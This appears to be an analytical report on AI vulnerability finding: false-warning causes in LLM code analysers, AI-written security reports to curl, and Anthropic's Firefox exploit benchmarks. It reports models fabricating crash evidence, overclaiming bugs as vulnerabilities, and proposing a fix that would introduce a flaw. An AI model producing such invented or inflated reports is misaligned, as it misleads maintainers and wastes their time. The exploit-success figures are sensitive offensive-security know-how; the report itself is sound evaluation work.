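IRIS made the most common mistake when it labelled `Map.put`, an ordinary Java operation for storing a value in a table, as a sink. Programs use this operation constantly, so one wrong label could generate many warnings. Another tool misread a variable called `new` in a Linux sound driver. In C++, `new` is the command for requesting memory, and the model flagged the result as something that might be an empty address. The driver is in C, where `new` can be an ordinary name, and here it held a small number.

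Claude Code's warning about a memory leak in the Linux kernel was a false alarm caused by missing context. A function called `create_cache` reserves memory and records it in a structure that belongs to its caller. If something then goes wrong, the function returns early without releasing the memory, which looks like a leak when the function is read alone. But the caller then runs a clean-up routine that finds the memory through the shared structure and releases it. Claude Code had access to the whole project but did not take this clean-up into account.

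One of the impossible routes was in Vim, an editor that has two versions of a function that removes a scroll bar, one for Windows and one for the Haiku operating system. Each copy of Vim contains only one of them. A model reported a flaw that would require two consecutive calls to this function to run different versions, first the Haiku one and then the Windows one.

The 63% in the table's top row is partly due to one configuration, IRIS with GPT-4, which supplied 1,640 of the row's 3,734 warnings. Without it, the share falls to 52%. In the January version, the top row's share was 19%, and missing context was the largest cause at 37%.

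The rules for assigning causes probably contributed to this change. Many false warnings have several causes, and the first step in the revised procedure is to check whether the tool picked a relevant point in the code. If it didn't, the warning is classified under that error even when the tool also missed a safeguard or lost track of the caller. This order is reasonable, since later reasoning can't correct a warning about the wrong line, but it makes the other problems look rarer than they are.

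### What a better model changed

Running the specialised detectors twice gives some idea of which mistakes a stronger model corrects. The table lists how many of the judged warnings were false, the share of false warnings caused by mistaking a harmless point for a dangerous one, and the average cost per project.

| Detector and earlier model | False warnings, earlier model | False warnings, GPT-5.4 | Harmless-point share, earlier → GPT-5.4 | Cost per project, earlier → GPT-5.4 |
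|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, GPT-4 | 1,870 | 211 | 88% → 55% | $2.59 → $2.02 |
| INFERROI, GPT-4 | 375 | 338 | 66% → 54% | $11.62 → $12.99 |
| LLMDFA, GPT-4 | 15 | 10 | 80% → 80% | $61.60 → $58.29 |
| RepoAudit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 385 | 395 | 59% → 75% | $172.77 → $85.15 |
| KNighter, o3-mini | 39 | 258 | 79% → 79% | $0.34 → $2.36 |

IRIS improved most with GPT-5.4. Its model mainly labels functions, and GPT-5.4 evidently does this better than GPT-4 did. In RepoAudit, the model follows values through the code. GPT-5.4 made fewer mistakes about execution order, but it still had to start from the same default list of sources, so the total number of false warnings hardly changed. KNighter with GPT-5.4 gave more than six times as many false warnings as before.

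On RxJava, a Java programming library, INFERROI gave 360 warnings with GPT-4 in the January version and 1,016 with GPT-5.4. The researchers sampled only 300 of the 1,016, so the column doesn't show all the false warnings a user would have had to read.

### How much work went into each warning

Claude Code made 2,702 tool calls (single actions, such as opening a file or running a search) across the 24 projects, and Codex made 1,415. That is about 21 calls per warning for Claude Code and 32 for Codex. Li, Jiang and colleagues conclude that Codex analysed each warning more thoroughly, which they say partly explains its lower false discovery rate.

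The figures give that explanation little support. Codex made about half as many calls as Claude Code, 59 per project compared with 113, and its ratio is higher only because it reported so few warnings. An agent could triple its calls per warning by deleting two thirds of its warnings, without investigating anything further. Showing that Codex checked its suspicions more carefully would require knowing how many calls it made for each one, including the suspicions it dropped.

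The costs also look different depending on what one divides by.

| Measure | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per project | $5.38 | $9.67 |
| Average time per project | 15 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Cost per warning | $2.93 | $1.77 |
| Cost per real warning | $3.69 | about $8.30 |

Claude Code cost less per warning than Codex but more than twice as much per real finding. Both amounts are small compared with the cost of checking the warnings. In January, the researchers spent more than 150 hours checking 385 warnings, or about 23 minutes each. At that rate, Codex's 44 warnings would take 17 hours to check, or about half an hour per real finding, and Claude Code's 131 would take 51 hours, or nearly two hours per real finding.

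Static analysers have no model costs, and Semgrep took less than a minute per project on average. At the other extreme, RepoAudit cost $1,248 on one project. LLMDFA needed more than $24 and 13 hours per warning with either model, and none of its warnings with GPT-5.4 were real.

### Can Codex judge its own warnings?

Codex helped label all the tools' warnings, including its own. If it wrongly flags safe code as vulnerable during the search, it may well make the same mistake when labeling the warning. This would lower its measured false discovery rate without making it more useful to a developer.

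The researchers checked 425 of Codex's decisions about the cause of a false warning, taking up to five for each combination of tool, cause and language group. They agreed with 87.76% of them, or an estimated 92.52% after weighting by how common each kind of warning was. Most disagreements concerned warnings with several causes. These results suggest that the table of causes is mostly reliable, but the check covered only warnings already classed as false. It couldn't detect false warnings that Codex had accepted as real, and those errors would raise Codex's own score.

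Other research suggests that how reliably a model judges warnings depends heavily on which warnings it is given. Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested three models on four sets of static-analyser warnings that people had labelled. The best F1 score for recognising false alarms ranged from 0.52 to 0.96 across the sets. Having models debate each other, or taking the most common of several answers, usually didn't help.

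Agents that can explore the code have done better in some tests. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) had agents judge warnings on real Java projects. The best configuration recognised 93.3% of CodeQL's false alarms in a sample of 50 warnings. On newer C and C++ code, an agent with Claude Sonnet 4 recognised 95.5%, compared with 36.4% for a single request without tools. But configurations that dismissed false alarms aggressively could also dismiss real vulnerabilities. All these warnings came from conventional tools, so the tests don't show how well an agent recognises its own mistakes.

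Two results weakly suggest that the labels in the revised study differ from what people would have decided. In January, the researchers judged all seven of IRIS's GPT-4 warnings on Spark, a small Java web framework, to be false. In the revised version, all 11 of its GPT-5.4 warnings on Spark count as real, though the better model may simply have found different things. LLMDFA's results changed in the opposite direction. The researchers accepted one of its 15 GPT-4 warnings in January, but none count as real in the revised version.

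Modest errors would not eliminate Codex's lead. About 26 of the 35 warnings counted as real would have to be false for its false discovery rate to equal Claude Code's. If a quarter of the 35 were false, Codex's rate would be about 40%, twice the reported figure but still half of Claude Code's. Independent experts could determine the actual rate by reading all 44 warnings, which should take two or three days.

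The exact rates are uncertain. With 2 false warnings out of 22, the true rate in C and C++ could plausibly lie between 1% and 29%. In Java, with 7 out of 22, it could lie between 14% and 55%. Even these ranges are too narrow if several warnings concern the same code, and Li, Jiang and colleagues ran each configuration only once. The apparent difference between the languages may be due to chance.

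Codex and Claude Code also ran different models, so the study can't separate the effect of GPT-5.4 from that of the agent's design. Better models than either are now available. Memorisation seems unlikely to explain the results, since 21 of the 24 projects were tested in versions newer than the reported end of both models' training data, and the researchers found no sign in the logs that the agents had relied on published descriptions of flaws. New versions do keep some older code, though, which may have been in the training data.

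### Few warnings or many

Codex's recall on the current projects is unknown, so its low false discovery rate doesn't mean that it found most of the flaws. An agent that reported only its most obvious finding in each project might have had an even lower rate.

The Java results suggest that Codex missed a good deal. IRIS with GPT-5.4 gave 57 real warnings, all in three projects, while Codex gave 15 across all 15 Java projects. If each of IRIS's warnings concerned a separate flaw, Codex reported at most about a quarter as many flaws as IRIS found. The gap is probably smaller, because IRIS gives a warning for each route and several routes can lead to the same flaw. Its 11 warnings on Spark may also be less reliable than their labels suggest. Even so, Codex very likely missed real vulnerabilities in OpenOLAT.

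IRIS's 57 real warnings came with 211 false ones. At 23 minutes per warning, reading the whole list would take about 103 hours, compared with about 8 hours for Codex's Java warnings. That works out to nearly two hours per real finding for IRIS and just over half an hour for Codex.

Running both agents is a lower-effort way to find more flaws. Together they gave 63 real warnings, which would be 35 to 63 distinct findings depending on how much they overlap, and up to 112 false ones. Claude Code would account for most of the extra checking, with 103 false warnings and at most 28 additional findings.

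Whether a tool that gives many false alarms is worth using depends on who checks its warnings and how much harm a missed flaw would do. A company that has to secure one important product may be willing to read four false warnings for each real one. A volunteer who maintains a library in the evenings may stop reading after the first few and miss the real flaws further down the list. The volunteer may also disagree about which findings matter, because a memory leak can be a real bug without helping an attacker.

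## AI vulnerability reports to the curl project, 2025 to 2026

The maintainers of curl, a tool and code library for transferring data over networks, face this problem with nearly every report they receive. curl has about 176,000 lines of C and runs in an estimated 30 billion installations, from phones to cars. Fuzzers test it continuously, and it has had five official outside audits. Outsiders also report vulnerabilities, and since 2025 more and more of them have used language models. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, regularly publishes figures on how many of the reports are right.

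The curl maintainers, who know the code and are responsible for its security, judge whether each reported finding is valid. However, the reports do not come from a controlled test. Reporters seldom name the model they used, many probably discard weak findings before reporting, and several people may report the same flaw. The share of reports that the maintainers confirm therefore measures the precision of all incoming reports together, not of any one tool.

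### How the team judges a report

Reports arrive mainly through HackerOne, a platform where outsiders can privately report flaws to organisations. As Stenberg explains in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), someone on the seven-person security team usually replies within an hour. Several members then spend between a few hours and several days studying the claim, running any code the reporter supplied and asking questions. They dismiss most reports quickly. If a report describes a defect that isn't a security problem, they move it to the public bug tracker as "just a bug". If they accept it as a vulnerability, they rate its severity as low, medium, high or critical, fix it, write an advisory and assign a CVE number.

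The curl team publishes every report after closing it, so outsiders can check the verdicts. Since October 26, 2026, it has handled reports of low and medium severity in public from the start. Each is labeled ASSESS at first and NONE, LOW or MEDIUM at the end, and anyone can argue for a different verdict.

One Friday in April 2026, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability and then decided that it was just a bug, according to his weekly email of April 18.

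### Invented reports and the end of the bounty

In 2019, curl began paying people who reported real vulnerabilities. By July 2025 the programme had produced 81 of them and cost more than $90,000, but the quality of the reports was falling. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop", his term for worthless reports written by a model. Only about 5% of the year's submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities.

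Some of these reports had no basis. Stenberg's slides for an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describe one in which the supposedly faulty function did not exist, the crash did not happen and the debugger output was made up. Another report, from May 2025, claimed a "novel exploit" in curl's handling of the HTTP/3 protocol. Stenberg used it as an example in an earlier talk covered by LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. A reader with the source code can refute such reports, but doing so takes time, and three or four team members looked at each one.

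Invented reports explain only part of the low rate of genuine ones. Without the obvious slop, the genuine share would have risen only from 5% to a little over 6%, because another 75% of all submissions were also wrong, or at least not vulnerabilities. Stenberg suspected that AI had a part in many of those too, but he couldn't tell.

The curl bug bounty ended on January 31, 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) called this an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". He had earlier doubted that ending the bounty would be enough, because many reporters seemed to believe they were helping.

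### Accurate reports in large numbers

The project also left HackerOne briefly and returned in March. By then the reports had changed. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem. The team was confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, slightly more than in 2024, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate.

The end of the bounty probably removed some of the worst reporters, but it can't explain why reports improved at so many projects at once. In an informal poll, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend. Better models are the likelier cause, perhaps together with reporters who had learned to use them. A few bad reports still came in. In August, the team banned a reporter who, in Stenberg's view, had been "grossly misled" by his AI.

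The curl team had more reports to review even as a larger share of them were confirmed. In early 2025, curl received about two reports a week, nearly all of them wrong. In one week of April 2026, it received seven and confirmed one, according to Stenberg's weekly email of April 11. The share of real vulnerabilities had roughly tripled, and so had the number of reports that were not vulnerabilities. By late May, Stenberg was counting more than one report a day. In October, curl received about ten a day for a time, according to his email of October 24.

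Most of the reports that failed in 2026 described a real defect, unlike the invented reports, but the team did not consider it a vulnerability. These made up about 43% of all reports on average. Around 15% were confirmed as vulnerabilities, which suggests that nearly 60% of reports identified something worth fixing, although the two averages may cover slightly different months.

The reports also came with better evidence. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that AI tools often supply good proofs of concept (PoCs). Producing one used to be a difficult part of a reporter's work, but now, he wrote, "it's just a prompt or two". The "weak PoC generation" in Lee and colleagues' summary of the older research no longer describes the reports curl receives. In the same post, Stenberg wrote that the models are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability and at judging a vulnerability's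 severity.

By mid-November 2026, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, as many as the bounty programme had produced in its first six years. According to Stenberg, only 14 came from mistakes that a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented. A sanitizer, which CyberGym relies on to detect flaws, would presumably have missed most of the other 67, because recognizing them requires knowing what the program should do. In one case, curl reused a connection after the user had changed the login certificate.

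### The Mythos scan in May

Most reports to curl come from people whose tools and methods are unknown, but a few large scans are better documented. Over the eight to ten months before May 2026, the project used AI tools from Aisle, ZeroPath and OpenAI to scan its code. These scans led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more CVEs.

In April, Anthropic had announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding security flaws that only selected organisations would get access. Stenberg accepted an offer of access for curl, but in the end somebody else ran the scan and sent him the results on May 6. The list contained five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". As Stenberg recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, his team spent several hours on them and reached a different conclusion:

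| Verdict of the curl team | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 1 |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 1 |
| False positive, because the documentation already describes the behaviour | 3 |

The scan included a second check of the source code for every candidate. That check can catch a misreading of the code, but it couldn't catch the error in these three findings, which described documented limitations as failures to work as promised.

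Mythos also listed about twenty bugs that it did not present as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found "barely any false positives" among them. The model was much better at finding defects than at identifying which ones mattered for security. If all twenty bugs were real, about 22 of the report's 25 findings (88%) were real defects, but only one of the five claimed vulnerabilities (20%) was a real vulnerability.

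Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing", since he saw no sign that it found more or better flaws than earlier tools. He acknowledged that the order of the scans makes this comparison hard. The first tool finds the easy flaws, and the next one searches code that no longer contains them. The scan also did not measure how well Mythos can exploit a flaw, which is a separate skill.

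The next curl release, in late June, gives a rough idea of how much the scan missed. It fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) lists four of them as medium severity and 14 as low. One had been in the code since March 2001. Aisle reported six of the 18, and one came from the Mythos scan.

curl counts a flaw as a vulnerability only if it has appeared in a release, and the previous release was on April 29, a week before Stenberg received the results. So nearly all 18 must have been in the code that Mythos read, apart from any that developers had already fixed in between. Mythos reported one of them, a recall of about 6% on the flaws that came to light within seven weeks. Its true recall was probably lower, because later searches found more. This was a single scan, though, and the other 17 flaws were the work of many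 people with many tools.

In June, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits had a similar yield with OpenAI's support. The engineer spent a week on curl, presumably using OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues. As of Stenberg's email of June 12, one was a confirmed vulnerability, and the others were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false positives. Stenberg doesn't specify how many of the 22 the engineer had presented as vulnerabilities, so the precision can't be compared with the 20% for Mythos.

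### Forty-five findings in November

At the end of October, a curl maintainer enrolled the project in OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans important open-source code and reports what it finds. The first results came on November 5 in an automated email reporting 45 vulnerabilities, of which the scanner rated one as medium severity and 44 as low. Each came with a description and a program to reproduce the problem, and many had a proposed fix. The email also included 23 ordinary bugs, which the team had not yet examined when Stenberg (2026) published the verdicts on the vulnerabilities two weeks later in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

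| Verdict of the curl team | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The completely wrong finding flagged correct code as vulnerable, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability the finding described. A developer who applied the fix without reading it would have made curl less secure.

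The precision of this batch of 45 findings is 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if every real defect counts. The lower figure matters to a security team that has to publish an advisory for each vulnerability, while the higher one matters to a developer who wants a more reliable program. curl's developers began fixing the bugs, and eleven of the reported problems were still open on November 18.

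OSS-Scanner's 11% is lower than the result for Claude Code in Semgrep's 2025 audit, where 14% of findings were real. But many of Claude Code's false reports were wrong about the code itself, whereas nine in ten of OSS-Scanner's findings correctly identified a defect. Li, Jiang and colleagues counted any real memory leak as a correct warning. Under a similar rule, OSS-Scanner's precision would be close to 90%.

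Stenberg wrote that the reports were high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". He added that many described problems no user had ever run into. He said the project might reconsider taking part if later batches were as trivial as this one.

### Where a bug becomes a vulnerability

Whether a defect in curl counts as a vulnerability depends on what the developers have promised in the documentation and on who could plausibly exploit the defect. curl's disclosure policy guarantees secure behaviour only when an application uses the library as documented. If the manual warns against passing a function the wrong kind of value and a programmer does so anyway, any dangerous result is the programmer's fault. The policy acknowledges that people can interpret the documentation differently. In April, several reports turned out to concern unclear documentation, so the remedy was to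 rewrite the text rather than the code.

Whether a flaw has a plausible attacker matters because many flaws are useless to anyone who could reach them. The policy rejects attacks that require tricking a user into running an unusual curl command, since the attacker could trick the user into running a far more destructive command instead. It also sets a higher bar for attacks that require existing access to the victim's computer. The same question arose when Lee and colleagues graded Linux proofs that worked only with administrator rights.

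Curl's policy usually treats a crash caused by a hostile server as a bug rather than a vulnerability, provided nothing worse follows. Such a server can already do comparable harm by stalling or sending enormous amounts of data, and applications that use curl have to cope with crashes anyway. The policy treats small memory leaks and transfers that never end similarly. The curl team would therefore assign the label NONE to many inputs that count as successes on CyberGym.

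Models that search thoroughly will keep producing borderline cases. libcurl, the library version of curl, has hundreds of options that programmers can combine in almost unlimited ways. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg describes reports based on combinations that nobody is likely to use. In other reports, the unexpected effect occurs every time, so any programmer who tested the application would notice it at once. In such cases, the report is accurate and the proof of concept works, but no real user is at risk.

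Some of the misjudgements may come from missing information rather than poor judgement. In *Not a Security Issue*, Nesbitt reports running a couple of AI-assisted scanners on curl in May, the day after Stenberg's post about Mythos. The scanners used the project's policy file to sort their findings, and they listed small leaks and crashes caused by a server separately, as real bugs that the policy doesn't count as vulnerabilities. Nesbitt found less noise than in comparable scans of projects without a written policy, but he gives no counts, so this is only an encouraging anecdote. Anthropic hasn't disclosed enough about how OSS-Scanner works to tell whether it used the policy when it labelled 45 findings as vulnerabilities.

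### A threshold that moved

curl's standard for a vulnerability became stricter during 2026. By November, the team was classing more of the unlikely or far-fetched problems as bugs, where it would once have accepted them as low-severity vulnerabilities. Stenberg had announced in October that he would decline more reports that did not hurt any users, and he was open about the reason. The maintainers were overloaded, and each confirmed vulnerability creates work for them and for everyone who has to install the update.

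The curl team can't reject all low-severity reports, because the CVE system allows appeals. If curl refuses to assign a CVE number to a real vulnerability, another organisation can assign one.

A moving threshold makes precision hard to compare over time. A tool that sent the same reports a year later could have a lower precision. The change may be enough to explain why OSS-Scanner's 11% was below the average for 2026. The difference could also be chance, since the team confirmed five of the 45 findings and would have confirmed about seven at a rate of 15% to 16%.

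The new threshold is a less likely explanation for the high share of bugs. At the usual rate of 43%, about 19 of the 45 findings would have been bugs, but 36 were. For the threshold to account for all 17 extra bugs, the team would have had to confirm 22 of the 45 findings under the old one, roughly three times the usual rate. More likely, OSS-Scanner sent far fewer reports with no defect behind them, 9% of its batch compared with about 40% of ordinary reports.

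### What an empty result proves

In July, the team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month so that its members could rest. Few came in after it reopened submissions. On August 24, Stenberg posted that only three CVEs were waiting for the next release, that Mythos couldn't find any more flaws and that OpenAI's Codex Security listed none. The post might have suggested that curl was nearly free of vulnerabilities.

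Aisle then ran its own system on the code. The next day, Stenberg posted a tally of 0 for Mythos and 29 for Aisle. Fort (2026) quotes both posts in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* and calls the result "six to zero", because six of Aisle's reports became CVEs in the September 2 release. All six were low severity. Stenberg's announcement of that release lists ten CVEs, including one for wcurl, a small companion program.

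Fort works for Aisle, but the curl team decided which reports were real, and Stenberg had published the empty results before anyone knew what Aisle would find. That makes the claim more credible than most vendor comparisons. It still isn't a controlled comparison, and nobody has published how long each tool ran, what it cost or how much people helped. Fort describes Aisle's system as autonomous, but Stenberg, in a warm October post about the company, credits its findings to AI tools backed by "a team of skilled humans".

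Aisle's precision can't be taken as 6 out of 29 either, because the curl team had probably not reached a verdict on every report. Stenberg wrote in an email on September 5 that the team had to stop assessing reports a few days before the release. It is also unclear whether the 29 include all six flaws. By Fort's account, Aisle reported three of them on August 26 and 27, after Stenberg had already counted 29, though Aisle may have sent a list first and the full reports later.

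Many of the remaining reports may well have been right. In October, Aisle announced that one audit of curl had produced 24 CVEs, 18 of them in that month's release. The other six are presumably those from September. Aisle may have sent more than 29 reports by then, so the precision is unknown but was probably well above 21%.

The October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities. One was high severity, a rating the project had given to only two flaws since 2021. An Anthropic employee had found it with OSS-Scanner and reported it on September 15, about three weeks after Mythos had found nothing. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the release forward by two weeks. Anthropic doesn't appear to have disclosed which model OSS-Scanner uses, so the later success may be due to a better model, a different procedure or luck.

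The September and October releases can be used to estimate how many flaws the two tools had missed. Three of September's ten CVEs were already known on August 24. Excluding those and any in wcurl, at least six of that month's flaws were new, and October's 22 bring the total to 28. Because curl counts only flaws in released code, nearly all of them must have been in the program when the tools found nothing.

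A tool with an independent 10% chance of finding each of 28 flaws would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. A tool that returned an empty list therefore probably had less than a 10% chance of finding any given flaw. This estimate assumes that both tools had searched the whole program again, but an empty list in Codex Security could also mean that the developers had dealt with all its earlier findings.

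Developers had been fixing what these tools found for months, which left behind the flaws that the tools tend to miss, so the low figure does not mean that either tool was poor from the start. When a tool is as consistent as GPT-5.5 was in Semgrep's repeated scans, another run will find almost nothing, however many flaws remain. An empty result then mainly shows that the developers have already fixed what that tool can find. Running a different tool reveals more than rerunning the same one, as Aisle's reports demonstrated, though Aisle's own earlier scans had presumably missed most of the flaws it reported.

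A model that reports nothing when it finds nothing is more useful to maintainers than one that always writes a report, because they don't have to read an empty result.

Stenberg has proposed a better way to tell whether a project is running out of flaws. If tools were finding nearly all of them, new reports should soon concern only recent code, and the number of bug fixes should fall. Neither had begun to happen when he looked at curl's figures in the spring of 2026. The vulnerabilities fixed in June included the one from 2001, and by the time of Stenberg's June 26 email, even the twentieth-oldest flaw ever found in curl had been there for more than twenty years.

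### How typical curl is

Few projects have had as much scrutiny as curl. Its developers have fixed the easy flaws, and with fewer flaws left, a smaller share of new vulnerability reports should be correct. A first AI scan of neglected code would probably find more vulnerabilities, and more serious ones. Stenberg expects any project that has never had an AI scan to find a "huge number" of flaws when it runs one.

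Curl turned out to have many more vulnerabilities than its reputation suggested. The 81 confirmed in 2026 amount to about one for every 2,200 lines of code. Nearly all were minor, and SecurityWeek noted in June that there were no public reports of attackers successfully exploiting any curl flaw. Many of the 81 would probably not have received a CVE in a project with a narrower definition of a vulnerability or less diligent maintainers, so the count reflects curl's thoroughness as well as the state of its code.

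The project's popularity also attracts beginners who hope for a quick success, which probably made the invented reports of 2025 more common there than elsewhere. It attracts companies that want to demonstrate their tools on well-known code too, so Aisle and Anthropic both had a reason to put more effort into curl than a typical reporter would put into an obscure library.

The change from invented to accurate reports is the finding most likely to hold elsewhere, because maintainers of many other projects have noticed it too. The exact percentages are less likely to hold, because curl has a detailed policy and several experts who apply it within days. In a project with neither, some of OSS-Scanner's 36 bugs would probably have become CVEs, and others would have sat unread.

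## From a finding to a working exploit: the Firefox tests

Most of the accurate reports that curl received in 2026 described defects of no real use to an attacker. Mozilla and Anthropic have published counts of the flaws that Claude models found in Mozilla's web browser, Firefox, and Anthropic has also measured how often the models could exploit them.

### The steps between a suspicion and an exploit

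A model that suspects a flaw after reading some code must first find an outside input, usually a web page in a browser's case, that can reach that code and trigger the fault. A crash or sanitizer report from that input is a proof of concept. An exploit must also gain something for the attacker, despite the defences that developers add to contain faults they haven't found yet.

A finding can fail at any of these steps. A check may reject the input before it reaches the flaw, or the fault may occur but give the attacker too little control to exploit it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found and triggered. They do not rate it as critical, because they think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

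The main defence in a browser is the sandbox, which runs a website's code in a process with very few rights, so an attacker who takes over that process still can't control the computer. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), a single serious bug is usually not enough to compromise Firefox, and real attackers generally have to combine several exploits.

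Models can be good at the early steps of developing an exploit and fail at the later ones. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ExploitBench, which divides the work into 16 capabilities, from reaching a flaw to running the attacker's own code. All the models could reach or trigger the flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, but only Mythos Preview could reliably get past the engine's internal sandbox.

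### What Claude Opus 4.6 found and what it could exploit

Anthropic first asked Claude Opus 4.6 to reproduce old Firefox vulnerabilities. It succeeded with a high percentage of them, but some may have been in its training data. Anthropic therefore had it search the current version of Firefox, where any flaw it found would be new. After twenty minutes the model reported a memory error in the JavaScript engine, and three researchers confirmed it. While they were checking and reporting that flaw, the model produced fifty more inputs that caused crashes. Mozilla encouraged the team to send everything in bulk without validating each crash first.

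| Stage | Count for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| C++ files scanned | nearly 6,000 |
| Reports sent to Mozilla | 112 |
| Reports that described a real bug | 112 |
| Vulnerabilities that received a CVE number | 22 |
| Vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated high severity | 14 |
| Flaws the model could exploit with the main defences removed | 1 |

Carlini and colleagues note that all 112 reports were true positives, because a sanitizer had already separated real memory errors from imagined ones. But Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* reports that only 22 of the bugs (20%) were relevant to security. Some of the less serious findings were failures of Firefox's internal checks, which fuzzers also tend to find. The 20% is not comparable with the precision figures from curl, because Anthropic sent Mozilla crashes without claiming that every one was a vulnerability.

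Anthropic then gave Opus 4.6 the flaws it had found and asked it to exploit them. To succeed, the model had to read and write a file on the target system, as an attacker would. It had a program that checked whether each attempt had worked. The model made about 350 attempts, which cost roughly $4,000 in total, and two succeeded.

Anthropic concluded that finding a vulnerability cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one. It didn't publish the cost of the search, but this ratio implies about $200 per vulnerability. Both exploits worked only in a test environment without the sandbox and some other protections, so Firefox's normal defences would have contained them.

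In February 2026, the older claim of weak results still held for exploits but no longer for proofs of concept, at least for memory errors in a program the model could run.

### Later models on the same test

In March, Anthropic wrote that the gap between models' ability to find flaws and their ability to exploit them was unlikely to last very long. By April, the gap had mostly closed on Anthropic's own Firefox test.

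For that test, Anthropic turned the earlier experiment into a fixed evaluation of 250 trials. The model receives crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, sorted into 50 categories, and makes five attempts from each. It works on Firefox's JavaScript engine in a set-up that imitates the process that runs a website's code, but without the sandbox and other defences. To fully succeed, the model must copy a secret file to another folder, which JavaScript alone can't do.

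| Model | Month in 2026 | Full exploits in 250 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 2 (0.8%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 181 (72.4%) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 221 (88.4%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 131 (52.4%) |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | 245 (98.0%) |

The percentages are shares of attempts, not of flaws. In the system card for Mythos Preview (a developer's report on how it tested a model), Anthropic reports that almost every successful run used the same two bugs, whichever category it started from. Anthropic then ran the test again without the crashes from those two bugs. *Firefox 147*, a summary of the evaluation, puts Mythos Preview's rate of full exploits in this second test at 4.4%. Across both tests, the model successfully used four distinct bugs, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

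This difference might not matter much to an attacker, who needs only one exploitable flaw, and Mythos Preview reliably picked the best ones from a large set. But a developer would be badly mistaken to read 72% as the share of Firefox crashes that the model could exploit. The same may be true of the 98% for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic reports only with all the crashes included. Much of the rise since April could come from exploiting the same two bugs more reliably.

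The 4.4% isn't a reliable measure of the model's skill either, because some of the remaining crashes may be impossible to exploit, even for an expert. Anthropic doesn't estimate how many.

Completing an exploit can still be difficult after the early steps succeed. Opus 5 gained at least partial control of the program in 87.2% of trials, almost as often as Mythos 5, which did so in 90.0%. But Mythos 5 nearly always completed the exploit after gaining that control, while Opus 5 failed to do so in about two fifths of such trials. In its July system card for Opus 5, Anthropic likewise says the model had improved at identifying vulnerabilities but was substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

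Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better after Anthropic removed the two most useful bugs. Anthropic's researchers suspect, based on a few transcripts, that the model recognised these bugs as promising but couldn't finish an exploit with either. Once they were gone, it explored the others more thoroughly. If that is right, choosing a bug and exploiting it are separate skills, and a model that is good only at choosing can waste time on bugs it can't exploit.

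Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off, so these results don't show what any customer can get the models to do. The version it released to the general public, Fable 5.1, has classifiers that detect requests for offensive work and, on most interfaces, sends them to the older Opus 4.8. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the newest models since November 9, are also the same underlying model with and without such safeguards, respectively, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

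### Tests with the defences on

ExploitBench keeps many of the defences that the Firefox test removes. It uses 41 flaws in V8 and leaves on the engine's internal sandbox and standard protections against memory errors. The model receives the vulnerable version and the patch that fixes the flaw. To succeed fully, the model must take control of the whole engine, which in a browser would be like controlling one tab, but it doesn't have to escape the browser's outer sandbox.

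Mythos Preview got that far with 21 of the 41 flaws, in up to six attempts at each. No other model did so in the same set-up, though one managed 2 of the 41 with its own proprietary tooling. In September, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 222 of 410 runs. Because this is a share of runs, it can't be compared directly with the 21 flaws.

A second benchmark, ExploitGym, is larger. It is also easier in one respect, because its main setting turns the defences off. It covers 898 flaws in open-source programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, and supplies a description of each flaw and an input that triggers it. With a two-hour limit per task, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the flaws (17%) and Opus 4.6 exploited 15 (2%).

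Mythos Preview did much better on ExploitBench than on ExploitGym, even though ExploitBench kept the defences on. The choice of flaws probably explains most of the gap. People already knew or strongly suspected that every flaw in ExploitBench could give an attacker control, whereas ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of its flaws can, even with defences off. If the true share is 65%, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable flaws in ExploitGym. Differences in difficulty and time limits presumably account for the rest.

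ExploitGym also counted an exploit as a success only if it used the flaw supplied with the task. Mythos Preview gained access in 226 tasks, but a judging model decided that it had used a different flaw in 69 of them. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 36 and 21. The rule makes sense for measuring how well a model exploits a given flaw, but an attacker could use either kind of exploit.

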